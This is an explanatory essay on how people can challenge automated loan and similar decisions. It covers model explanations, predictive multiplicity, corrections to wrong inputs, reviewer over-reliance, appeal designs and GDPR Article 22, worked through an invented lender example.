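A LIME coefficient with the wrong sign establishes less. For someone at 0.60 in the same example, the true probability rises with $x$ while the model's score falls. The model gives this person 0.80 instead of 0.60, but it correctly approves them and everyone else within 0.1 of them. The theorem about LIME also applies only if the surrogate has enough local fidelity. Suppose LIME finds that each extra £1,000 of income lowers the score by 0.006, and income in the altered files has a standard deviation of £3,000. That slope accounts for a spread of 0.018 in the scores. If LIME's typical error is 0.018 or more, the theorem doesn't apply, and the wrong sign may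 come from the surrogate rather than the model.

The result about Anchors leaves out an important case, that of a person whom the model refused even though she satisfies a rule that really is sufficient for approval. Her refusal is wrong, and she doesn't need an Anchor to show it. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample avoids this case only because the rule covers values below 0.5 and the person's value is 0.55. Lending has few rules that are sufficient for approval, but benefits law has many, because legislation often lists the conditions that entitle someone to a payment. If a claimant meets all of them and is still refused, a flag that cites the broken rule can justify reversal by itself, as long as the facts in the file are right.

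### When equally good models disagree

The lender could have split its data differently, used another random seed or changed a setting, and ended up with a model that performed about as well overall but approved our applicant. Researchers call the collection of comparably good models the Rashomon set, and they call disagreement within it about one person predictive multiplicity. This disagreement is the first kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues accept as grounds for reversal.

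Suppose the lender trains 100 comparable models, of which 35 approve her and 65 refuse. If refusal is the right decision, 35 models are wrong about her. If approval is right, 65 are wrong. Either way, at least 35 of the 100 are wrong. With $a$ for the share that approve,

$$\Pr(\text{a randomly drawn model is wrong about her}) \geq \min(a,\ 1-a) = 0.35.$$

It would be easy to read this as a 35% chance that her refusal is wrong, but that doesn't follow. The lender has already drawn its model, and it is one of the 65 that refuse. Let $q$ be the probability that approval is right. Her refusal is wrong with probability $q$, while the probability that a randomly drawn model is wrong is

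$$0.65\,q + 0.35\,(1-q).$$

If $q$ is zero, this still equals 0.35. All the errors then come from models that would have approved her, which the lender never used. The bound is also the same if 65 models approve and 35 refuse, although that split would be much better for her.

The split does mean that the lender can't defend the refusal by claiming that its data and methods required it, because the same data and methods would often have produced an approval. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* explains that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, which is separate from whether it is correct. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that Black and colleagues named the resulting difficulty a "crisis of justifiability". *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) replies that, on one definition, a model from the set cannot be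 arbitrary, but accepts that relying on one model for a very large number of decisions can still be unfair. An applicant refused by many lenders using the same model has a stronger complaint than one who can try elsewhere.

A 35–65 split therefore supports a review but is weak grounds for reversing the decision. If 90 of the 100 models approved her, the lender would be relying on an outlier and would need a good reason to prefer that model to the rest. It might have one, but the bound assumes that it does not and that her file is accurate.

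A reviewer should also look at the scores. If all 100 models put her between 0.68 and 0.72, they agree about her fairly well, and their decisions split because the threshold falls within that range. Approving or refusing her then makes little difference to the lender's expected profit. If the scores run from 0.40 to 0.90, the lender doesn't know much about people like her, and more information could change its estimate considerably.

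### How often do good models disagree?

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They trained 78 simple scoring models to predict whether people would return to prison within five years, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The models weighted the same facts differently, but all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, and two models chosen at random agreed for 91%. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

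In the remaining 30%, two models picked at random must have disagreed about roughly three people in ten. If the models split the same way on everyone in that group, the split would be about 18 to 82, so our applicant's split of 35 to 65 would be unusually close to even.

Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The study's basic scoring models were wrong about some 35% of people in the test year. If the 78 were too, two of them would both be wrong about the same 30% or so, and only one would be wrong in another 9%. Most errors would then produce no disagreement at all. ("Wrong" here means that the person's later behaviour differed from the prediction, and even a perfect estimate of the probabilities would not prevent all such errors.)

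*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) reports more disagreement in data on COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. For 48% of people, at least one of 500 comparable decision trees gave a different prediction from the rest. An exhaustive search found more than two million comparable trees but raised the figure only to 52%. These percentages don't show how many people had a serious case, because a single differing tree among 500 gives a bound of just 0.002.

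The rates also depend on which models count as comparable. In two of their other experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues included any model within ten percentage points of the best accuracy. Singh and Castillo set the limit at about one point, and also required every model to treat improvements in a prisoner's record as lowering risk. A lender could produce almost any amount of disagreement among the models by loosening the limit.

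How the lender trains the alternatives also matters. In an artificial dataset where the right answer was a coin toss for half the people, Frohnapfel and colleagues found that 10,000 trees trained on identical data missed much of the conflict, while 200 trees, each trained on a fresh random sample of the same records, came close to the true amount. A handful of models is too few. If 35% of all comparable models would approve our applicant, five randomly chosen ones will be unanimous about 12% of the time, and the lender would then estimate her bound at zero. Freiesleben and colleagues add that nobody should look at her file when choosing the models. Otherwise, either she or the lender could search for a model that supports their side.

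Researchers differ on what an operator should do with a conflicted case. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that a person look at it, which is the triggering standard. Singh and Castillo go further for decisions that punish people. Their rule gives each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns, so one favourable model is enough to overturn an unfavourable score. They call this a "built-in appeal", because prisoners can't see the competing models or afford to argue about them.

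For the 2019 releases, the rule wrongly classed 27.8% of people who stayed out of prison as future reoffenders, compared with 43.0% for the basic scoring models, but it missed more actual reoffenders (31.1% against 17.0%). The lower rate of false positives probably came partly from the training data, which for 2015 to 2018 included only people who had already reoffended. Models trained on it would lean towards high risk, and taking the lowest score corrects for that. A lender that copied the rule would approve anyone whom any comparable model approved. The more models it trained, the more people it would approve, in effect lowering its threshold without deciding to.

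### Mistakes in the file

Incorrect inputs are much stronger grounds for challenging a decision. Suppose our applicant proves that the missed payment in her file belongs to someone with the same name. The lender deletes it and reruns the same model. If her score rises to 0.73, the lender should reverse the refusal, since its own model would have approved her on the correct facts. If her score rises only to 0.66, the error was real but didn't change the decision.

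If correcting an error in an applicant's file changes the model's decision, the original decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues state this as a theorem, which assumes that the model decides correctly whenever its inputs are correct. No real model is that good, but a lender can hardly reject the assumption while using the model on everyone else. This is also the only kind of evidence that needs neither a second model nor a statistical argument, but the applicant has to know what is in her file, and someone has to rerun the model with the corrected entry.

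Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find mistakes in the records behind a decision. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, who is refused a mortgage because the bank's records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her that a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure would have been enough, she can see that hers is already below it and that the records are wrong. But if the bank tells her about her deposit instead, the explanation doesn't reveal the error. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking whether they are right.

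### Facts the model never had

A file can be accurate and still omit facts that would change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and a version history of her essay. A detector that analyzes only the text doesn't take this evidence into account. The accusation may have been reasonable given the text alone, but it no longer is once the professor has seen the drafts.

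The argument relies on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available to them. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with a proof that using extra evidence cannot raise the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the model estimates the probabilities perfectly both with and without that evidence. For a plain count of errors, the result holds at a threshold of 0.50 but can fail at our lender's threshold.

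Suppose a lender has 100 applicants whose files all imply a 0.72 chance of repaying, and a default costs it about 2.33 times what a repaid loan earns. It approves them all and 28 default. Now suppose further evidence shows that 50 of them have a 0.60 chance of repaying and the other 50 have a 0.84 chance. The lender refuses the first 50, of whom 30 would have repaid, and approves the others, of whom 8 default. Its wrong decisions rise from 28 to 38, but its losses from them fall from 65 times the profit on one repaid loan to 49 times. The extra evidence can't increase errors weighted by their cost to the lender, but it can increase the number of people the lender wrongly refuses.

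In practice, no model includes every fact an applicant might bring. Suppose our applicant explains that she moved twice in a year because her employer relocated her. The lender has no repayment statistics for that situation, so she has to argue that it makes her a better risk, and a reviewer has to decide how much better. Applicants also submit only the evidence that helps them, so a reviewer who accepts every letter is still not using all the evidence. Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist when the applicant applies, as when someone will repay only because she is about to win the lottery.

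Explanations can help here by showing people which facts to look for. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have rated his risk lower if he ate meat. Vegan diets can lead to fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. If the model is right about 95% of people, he now has a reason to think he is among the other 5%.

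He would need a good deal of medical knowledge to make that argument, as Huang and Grote acknowledge. Even then, the argument would be incomplete, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue. He has removed one reason for the prediction without showing that the prediction is wrong, so he has grounds to ask for a review but not to have the decision overturned.

### Letting people test their own suspicions

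An operator that supplies only one counterfactual is unlikely to pick the one a person needs for a challenge. Huang and Grote give the example of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. An employer could truthfully tell someone in his position that a doctorate would have got him the job, but he needs to know whether a better result on the personality test would have done so. If it would, he still has to show that his illness affected the result and that it had little bearing on the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same score might not.

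When a feature is directly prohibited, the counterfactual alone may be enough to support a challenge. In Huang and Grote's example, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. They argue that he may rely on the counterfactual about race even if the extra year is the smaller change by the employer's distance measure. They set two conditions: the employer must not be allowed to use the feature, and the decision must depend on it robustly enough to justify a review.

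Prohibited features can also act together. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were different. Checking each feature separately would miss this. Five yes-or-no features have 31 combinations to test, and each additional feature roughly doubles that number.

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals and test them on the model a limited number of times. This makes it harder for an operator to provide only the explanations that suit it. Some limit is necessary because unlimited access would let people reconstruct the model or infer private information about others, but each extra query gives a person a better chance of finding what she needs. She could test her strongest suspicions first or spread her queries over different parts of her file.

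Many people won't know which questions to ask. Behm knew about his diagnosis but might not have connected it with a personality test. Huang and Grote compare this with a patient who can't say which of their habits is causing a headache until a doctor asks the right questions. They suggest using case workers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes. This would be expensive and would lose much of the appeal of counterfactual explanations, which were cheap and easy for anyone to understand. People who learn how the model works might also use that knowledge to game it, which is easier for those who are already well off.

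Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to query the model, mainly to test corrected inputs. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because one is about what is enough to start a review and the other is about what is enough to reverse a decision. Both conclude that a single standard explanation is not enough.

### What each kind of flag can support

A large gap between the primary model and its surrogate can start a review. It doesn't count as predictive multiplicity, because the lender trained the surrogate to copy scores and has no reason to think it predicts repayment equally well. Our applicant's gap is useful mainly because it drew attention to the two changes of address in her file. If they belong to somebody else, the lender can correct the file and rerun the model. If they are hers, she can explain them. Either could lead to a reversal, but the reversal would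 depend on what the reviewer finds, since the flag only shows where to look.

A disagreement between the primary model and the independent model comes closer to multiplicity, provided that the independent model is about as accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues would also require the two to come from the same model selection process, and a readable model built separately might not qualify. Either way, it is only one model, so the lender should train a larger set and count how many approve her before treating the disagreement as serious. All of these models would be trained on data from applicants the lender accepted, so even a large majority for approval could be a shared extrapolation error.

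A surrogate may show a reason that makes no sense, such as a higher score for requesting a larger loan. If the primary model turns out to have the same fault, the lender should review the cases the fault could have affected. A reversal is justified only if the lender repairs the fault and the repaired model approves the applicant.

Forbidden reasons are different because the objection to them is ethical. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set ethical grounds aside, but they note that data can reflect past discrimination and that a protected characteristic can be predictive and still be wrong to use. By their definitions, a refusal could be normatively and epistemically correct and still be discriminatory. Someone who challenges a refusal as discriminatory doesn't have to show that they would have repaid.

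The lender's second applicant scored 0.64, and his surrogate would have approved him without the penalty for his postcode. That is enough for a review. Before overturning the decision, the lender should rerun the primary model on his file with a range of other postcodes. If nearly all of them lead to approval, the decision depended on something the lender's own policy forbids, and the lender should reverse the refusal. If only the one or two wealthiest postcodes lead to approval, the evidence is much weaker, since the same is probably true of many people refused by a narrow margin. A model that passes this test could still discriminate by race, because the test changes only the postcode and leaves every other proxy for race in the file.

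## What happens to a decision after it is flagged?

If the system only adds our applicant's flagged case to a list, the lender can leave it there and the refusal stands. To be accountable, the lender has to give the flag to a named reviewer, set a deadline for an answer, require a reason, and keep the answer where someone else can check it.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks for similar safeguards when people appeal. Deadlines should be short and public, and an operator's silence should not count as a refusal. Reviewers should respond to every substantial point, and the operator should not be able to withhold the record from them. Someone who has appealed can complain when the deadline passes, but our applicant may not know that her case was flagged. The lender therefore needs its own remedy for late reviews, such as passing overdue cases to a more senior reviewer.

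Naming a reviewer and setting a deadline does little if the reviewer can't do the work. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a medical paper with four conditions for real oversight: the reviewer must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. An underwriter with ten minutes per flag has time to sign a form but not to write to the applicant and wait for a reply.

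The reviewer is responsible for the flagged decision, but it may be unclear who is responsible for the model. In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 people who develop AI at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and found no agreement on this. One thought a technology's creators were as responsible for what happens to it as the people who decide how to use it. Another said whether a system still works in ten years is outside the developers' control. The lender could settle this by naming an owner for each model, to whom reviewers report any fault that affects more than one case.

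### A record of one flag

To examine a decision later, an operator must have kept the inputs, the relevant circumstances and the version of the model that made it, as Aler Tubella and colleagues point out. A lender that retrains every month and keeps only the latest model can't reproduce the 0.62. One of the developers whom Sanderson and colleagues interviewed also wanted to record what the system suggested, what the user did instead and how it turned out. For our applicant, the finished record might look like this:

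| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused on 7 September 2026: score 0.62, approval at 0.70 |
| Inputs | Age 34; income £30,000; credit use 18%; six years with one employer; two changes of address in the past year |
| Source of inputs | Addresses from a credit bureau, matched on name and year of birth; the rest from her application |
| Model versions | Primary 4.2, surrogate 4.2b, independent 2.0 |
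| Outputs | Primary 0.62, surrogate 0.74, independent 0.77 |
| Reason for the flag | Surrogate gap 0.56 (cut-off 0.54), falling to 0.08 without the address changes |
| Reviewer | M. Osei, senior underwriter; answer due 21 September |
| Reviewer's first view | Approve (from the file alone, before seeing any score) |
| Evidence | Address history sent to the applicant on 9 September; she replied with six years of council tax bills for one address |
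| Finding | The address changes belong to someone else with the same name and year of birth |
| Result | File corrected, primary model now gives 0.72, loan approved on 16 September |
| Similar cases | 240 refusals since March relied on the same matching rule; sent to the owner of the credit bureau data |

The flag pointed to the address changes, the applicant supplied the evidence, and the primary model approved her once the file was correct, so the reviewer didn't have to decide which model was better.

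The lender should require the same record when a reviewer upholds a refusal as when they reverse one. If only reversals need a written reason, reviewers can clear a case faster by upholding the refusal.

Keeping this much data about people can conflict with privacy rules. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest rerunning a contested decision under observation instead of storing a full log. The rerun would still reveal some violations, but the lender would need her original inputs and the old model, so it would have to keep some records.

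### Other people with the same problem

Our applicant's file was wrong because the lender accepted a match on name and year of birth. Suppose the lender checks the other 240 refusals against full dates of birth and finds 31 files that contain a stranger's addresses. It corrects the files and reruns the primary model, and nine of the 31 applicants now score at least 0.70. The lender can approve all nine, even if some never complained and the system never flagged them.

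Some faults that a reviewer might miss in a single case could become obvious across many appeals. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needed. Care for Black patients in the data tended to cost less at the same level of need, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them. US federal courts sometimes combine separate cases that raise the same issue, and Cohen and colleagues suggest doing the same with appeals against algorithms. They also suggest a specialised central team whose rulings could guide developers as precedents guide courts.

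The lender could sort closed records by the feature behind each flag and have someone read them in batches. If 40 of the reviewers' notes in one month mention address changes, the lender should check how it collects addresses before it reviews the next applicant.

Abiri wants operators to publish a register of appeals, their outcomes and any rules that changed as a result. This would let outsiders see whether an operator corrects the cause of an error or only the cases of people who complain. His proposal also includes compensation where appropriate. If a lender reverses a refusal after six months, the applicant may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and offering her the original loan doesn't refund the extra interest she has paid.

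### Checking the decision against written rules

Many disputes have no definite answer, unlike the question of whose address it is, and researchers have proposed several ways to handle them. Aler Tubella and colleagues treat a challenge as a request to verify that the system followed a written specification, which they call the organisation's compliance contract. To write it, lawyers and developers list the laws and standards that apply, turn them into precise conditions in a language that a program can check, and discuss the result with staff and, where possible, users and regulators. If a regulator has accepted the contract, the operator can dismiss a complaint by showing that the system met every condition.

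The difficult step is making the conditions precise. After the complaints about Lufthansa's fares, Germany's competition authority asked whether the prices were comparable to those of earlier years. Aler Tubella and colleagues turn this into a test: the price range for a class of seat may not differ by more than 30% from the average for the same class, route and day over the previous five years. Nothing in the word "comparable" implies 30%, so whoever chooses the number decides many of the disputes in advance. (The authority cleared Lufthansa, but it made clear that the company's use of an algorithm to set the fares had no bearing on the outcome.)

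Our lender could write conditions such as "no address enters a file unless the full name and date of birth match" and "changing the postcode alone never changes the decision". A program can check both if the lender has kept its records. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their method to work best when the regulation is clear and concerns the system's own behaviour. The method is harder to apply when checking a rule requires a lot of knowledge about the outside world or reasoning about causes and consequences.

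A lender's prediction can also be bad without breaking any rule. If the two changes of address had really been our applicant's, the lender could have met every condition and still refused a good borrower, and the contract would then help the lender defend the refusal.

### Algocate

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer distinguish descriptive explanations from justifications, which must rest on a norm from outside the model. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* cites them for the view that the usual explanation methods are inadequate for contesting decisions. In their tool, Algocate, a person contests a decision by stating why it seems wrong, and the reply must appeal to a norm.

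Suppose the moves on our applicant's record really were hers, and she argues that six years in one job should outweigh them. The lender might respond by citing its lending policy or the records of past borrowers with long employment and recent moves. If 85% of those borrowers repaid, the norm supports her, and the lender has to find a better reason or accept her argument.

This design requires the operator to state its norms in a form a program can use, and someone has to decide which norm takes priority when two conflict. It works less well if the operator's own past decisions are the only norm available. A lender that has always been too harsh on people who move often could justify refusing our applicant by showing that it refused everybody like her.

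### Linking the arguments for and against

Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a set of arguments, with links to show which ones attack or support which others. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* illustrates the idea with a lender whose model follows simple rules. A person in work with no career breaks counts as continuously employed and gets the loan, and anyone else is refused. One applicant took a career break because his employer encouraged him to train. With one more round of argument added, his dispute looks like this:

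| | Argument | Made by | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuse him, because he has not been continuously employed | Lender | n/a |
| B | His employer encouraged the break for training, so it should not count | Applicant | A |
| C | Nothing on file shows that the employer encouraged it | Lender | B |
| D | A letter from the employer confirms it | Applicant | C |

Under a simple rule for settling such disputes, an argument fails if any argument that still stands attacks it. Nothing attacks D, so D stands and C, which D attacks, fails. B therefore stands and defeats A, which leaves the lender with no reason to refuse him. The lender could reopen the dispute by attacking D, for example by showing that the letter is a forgery.

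Other methods weigh the arguments. One common formula starts each argument $a$ with a weight $w(a)$ and reduces its strength $s(a)$ according to the strength of its attackers:

$$s(a) = \frac{w(a)}{1 + \sum_{b \text{ attacks } a} s(b)}$$

If every weight is 1, D has a strength of 1, C has 1/2, B has 1/1.5, or 0.67, and A has 1/1.67, or 0.60. Without the letter, A's strength would be 0.67. The letter determines the outcome under the first method but barely weakens the case for refusal under the second, so the lender has to choose its method before it knows the arguments.

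If the applicant wins, the lender changes the rule so that breaks for training no longer count against anybody. The correction automatically covers similar cases. A regulator could also challenge the rule without waiting for it to harm an applicant.

The design requires reasons that people can argue with, and a list of important features often has too little detail for that. In another of the paper's examples, an applicant has taken parental leave. Knowing that "career breaks" lowered her score helps her less than seeing the rule that turns a break into a refusal, because she can object to that rule as biased against parents. A surrogate, which the paper lists among the possible sources, can supply such rules when the primary model has none. But if the surrogate gives the wrong reason, the applicant may win an argument about a rule that the primary model never used.

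The lender also needs a way to change the primary model after losing an argument, which is hard when the model is a forest of 1,000 trees with no rule about career breaks to edit. Somebody has to turn letters and phone calls into arguments and decide which arguments attack which. The position paper says that complete systems will take considerable engineering work. A proven mistake in the file is among an applicant's best grounds for a reversal, but the paper sets aside disputes about a person's inputs as trivial because correcting an input doesn't require changing the model.

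### Do reviewers notice when the model is wrong?

Each of these designs still relies on people to judge at least some disputes. Many of the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied called for human review, but only a few mentioned that reviewers have biases of their own or that review takes time and money. LINC's *Human supervision and decision-support* (2024), from the research lab of the French data protection authority, identifies two obstacles to effective review: people trust the system too much, and they can't see why it made its suggestion. Explanations are meant to remove the second obstacle, but they could also lead people to trust the system even more.

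Reviewers rarely disagree with the system. Officials in Catalonia depart from RisCanvi, the prison service's risk tool, only 3.2% of the time, according to research cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Yet only about 18% of the prisoners whom the tool classes as high risk go on to reoffend. This suggests that officials seldom question high scores, even though those scores are usually wrong. The figures don't show how many mistakes officials missed, because the 3.2% covers all risk levels and the tool may be right about most low-risk prisoners.

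Experiments can measure missed errors directly, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice with or without an explanation in ordinary language:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice correctly | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice, but the study found no evidence that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. The small fall in the odds of correcting wrong advice (second row) could easily be chance. Some harm is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 31% fall in those odds to a 20% rise.

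In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people judged claims with an AI system's help. The researchers expected explanations of the system's uncertainty to work best, but the type of explanation made no detectable difference to how often people relied on wrong advice (p = 0.307). One participant said the explanations sometimes exposed errors in the AI's logic. But participants reported using them less often when the AI was wrong (48.1%), which is when a reviewer most needs them, than when it was right (55.5%).

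*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several earlier studies with more worrying results, in which written explanations supporting a prediction caused over-reliance because people accepted plausible text without checking it. The effect may depend on the reader's experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice and then saw the AI's suggestion. When a wrong suggestion came with a written explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with some experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than written explanations did (59.0%). The researchers didn't test these differences statistically, so this evidence is only suggestive.

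The recent experiments give little reason to expect that explaining a refusal will help a reviewer notice when it is wrong. None tested a reviewer who sees two models disagree and gets an explanation from each. The closest evidence comes from Reingold and colleagues, who found that an opposing explanation reduced over-reliance.

Another option is to hide the primary model's answer from the person who decides. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) compares withholding uncertain predictions with showing them alongside a warning. It recommends the warning because the person then has both the prediction and some idea of its reliability. It also cautions that, with either method, people may simply approve the predictions shown without a warning. Flags create the same risk, because a reviewer handling an appeal may take the absence of a flag as evidence that the refusal was right.

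### Does it help to judge the case first?

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see an AI system's assessment before or after making their own judgement. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three criminal cases with witness statements and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI system gave an assessment that agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's assessment first, and the others judged first.

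| Participants whose own judgement was accurate | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Case in which the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Both cases in which the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Seeing a wrong answer first made people much less accurate. Few accepted it outright (25 of the 150), but many hedged by choosing a "medium" probability of guilt, which counted as inaccurate. Seeing a right answer first improved accuracy by almost as much as a wrong one reduced it.

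A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, left out the ambiguous witness statements so that the right answer was obvious. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged the case before seeing the AI's answer put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw the AI's answer first.

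Whether the lender should make reviewers judge first therefore depends on how often the primary model is wrong in the cases they see. Judging first gives more accurate judgements only if the AI is wrong in more than about 41% of cases. This is a rough estimate from the first experiment, and it assumes that people's accuracy in one of the two correct cases was unrelated to their accuracy in the other. The primary model is wrong in 8% of all the lender's refusals, so hiding the score from reviewers would make their judgements less accurate overall. It is wrong in 34% of flagged refusals, which is close enough to 41% that neither order has a clear advantage.

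The advantage of judging first also faded once participants in the first experiment saw the AI's assessment, which they could then confirm or change. When the AI was wrong, 43.2% of those who had judged first ended up with an accurate answer, compared with 34.2% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is therefore worth writing down a reviewer's first view, as in our applicant's record, and the reason if the reviewer later abandons it.

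The participants were members of the public and the cases were invented. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier work in which professionals and laypeople behaved alike, but underwriters who review loans every day may do better.

### What review does to the number of errors

In the invented lender example, the system flagged 480 of the 800 wrong refusals, along with 920 correct ones. Suppose reviewers reverse 70% of the flagged refusals that were wrong and mistakenly reverse 5% of those that were correct. They correct 336 errors and create 46 new ones by approving applicants the lender should have refused. That leaves 510 wrong decisions: 320 that the system never flagged, 144 that reviewers upheld, and the 46 new ones. Review therefore removes a net 290 errors, or about one for every five cases examined.

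These reviewers perform much better than the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The second and third rows below show the results if reviewers performed like those participants, assuming that everyone who failed to follow correct advice would have reversed a correct refusal.

| Reviewers | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 70%, wrongly reverse 5% | 336 | 46 | 510 |
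| Like participants without explanations | 192 | 277 | 885 |
| Like participants with explanations | 181 | 234 | 853 |

In both of the lower rows, the lender ends up with more wrong decisions than the 800 it started with. These figures are not forecasts, since that experiment wasn't about lending, but they show that the 5% matters as much as the 70%. About two-thirds of the flags are right refusals, so reviewers who correct 40% of the wrong refusals do net harm if they also reverse more than 21% of the right ones. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that this is the usual pattern, because people are bad at judging the quality of an algorithm's output and their overrides typically make decisions worse.

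The lender can reduce the new errors by allowing reversals only on evidence that the primary model didn't have, such as a corrected file. It can also test its reviewers by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work, including some files in which it has planted a stranger's address. A reviewer who misses most of the planted addresses is unlikely to be catching real errors of that kind.

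### Should people review cases only on appeal?

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping people out of the original decision and involving them only when somebody appeals. The proposal is mainly about medicine but is meant to apply to lending too. Reviewing only appeals saves money because most decisions go unchallenged. It also keeps reviewers from making good decisions worse, which the experiments suggest is a real danger.

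Appeals also let applicants mention facts that are in nobody's data, which a flag can't reveal. Psychologists call a fact too rare for any statistical model to include a "broken-leg cue", after an example in which a model predicts that a professor will go to the cinema without knowing that he has just broken his leg. Cohen and colleagues apply this idea to kidney transplants. An algorithm may sensibly consider the distance between donor and recipient, but Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a reviewer might make an exception for a patient there.

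Under this proposal, reviewers would re-examine some decisions more closely than others, as appeal courts do. On questions of accuracy, where the model may be better than a person, the reviewer would step in only for a clear error. On whether the model is unfair or badly specified, the reviewer would decide afresh, without deferring to the model. Our lender's reviewer would therefore leave a score alone unless it was obviously mistaken, but would examine a postcode penalty afresh. It isn't always clear at first which kind of question a case raises. For example, our applicant's case looked like a dispute about accuracy until she sent in her council tax bills.

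The obvious weakness is that people have to appeal. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* objects that people already harmed by a decision must ask for help themselves, and that the remedy can be slow. Even if reviewers corrected every wrong refusal they saw on appeal, 336 of the 800 wrongly refused applicants (42%) would have to appeal for the lender to correct as many errors as it did with flags.

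Cohen and colleagues recognise the problem, but some of their suggestions conflict. An operator could limit the number of appeals by charging a fee, penalising frivolous appeals or choosing which ones to hear. It could encourage good appeals by providing free "appeal assistants" or even rewarding people who win. A fee seems a poor fit for lending, because it would deter the applicants with the least money. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that they have little direct evidence comparing different ways of involving people, so the case for their design rests mostly on the analogy with courts.

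They object to routine review mainly because checking every decision gives up the advantages of automation. This objection is weaker when reviewers check only flagged decisions, which in the lender's example are 14% of refusals. Appeals can catch errors that flags miss, such as a false entry that misleads both models. The lender could therefore use both, and let a flag prompt an appeal. When the system flags a refusal, the lender would send the applicant the entries behind the flag, ask whether they are correct, and tell her how to appeal if they are not. A reviewer would then start with her answer as well as the scores.

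## What rights do people have to challenge a decision, and how often do they use them?

The EU's GDPR and AI Act, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act, US credit law and Colorado's AI Act all restrict automated decisions in some way, but none requires an operator to build a surrogate or flag its own decisions. A lender that writes to our applicant about a flag therefore does so by choice. Most of these laws give her some information and a way to object, and some also entitle her to have a person review the case.

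### When is a score a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on contract or consent must still let applicants have a person intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

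When a lender buys scores from another company, as many do, it isn't obvious who made the decision. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman, known as OQ, a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

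The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the loan applicant, OQ, might not get an explanation from anyone. The agency could say it hadn't made a decision, and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

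The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that operators must respect even if nobody complains. A national law that authorises automated decisions must give people at least the same rights to obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the result.

Our lender trains its own model and automatically refuses everyone who scores below 0.70, so Article 22 clearly applies to it. The ruling matters more to a lender that buys scores and has a clerk sign the refusals. The court didn't say how often the clerk must depart from the score before the lender no longer draws strongly on it, but a lender whose clerk refuses nearly everyone with a low score is in much the same position as the banks that used SCHUFA.

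Article 22 also still applies to a lender that reviews only flagged cases. In the earlier example, reviewers examine 14% of refusals, and the other 86% remain fully automated. An applicant can ask for human intervention whether or not the system flagged her case, so the lender can't refuse her request on the grounds that the two models agreed.

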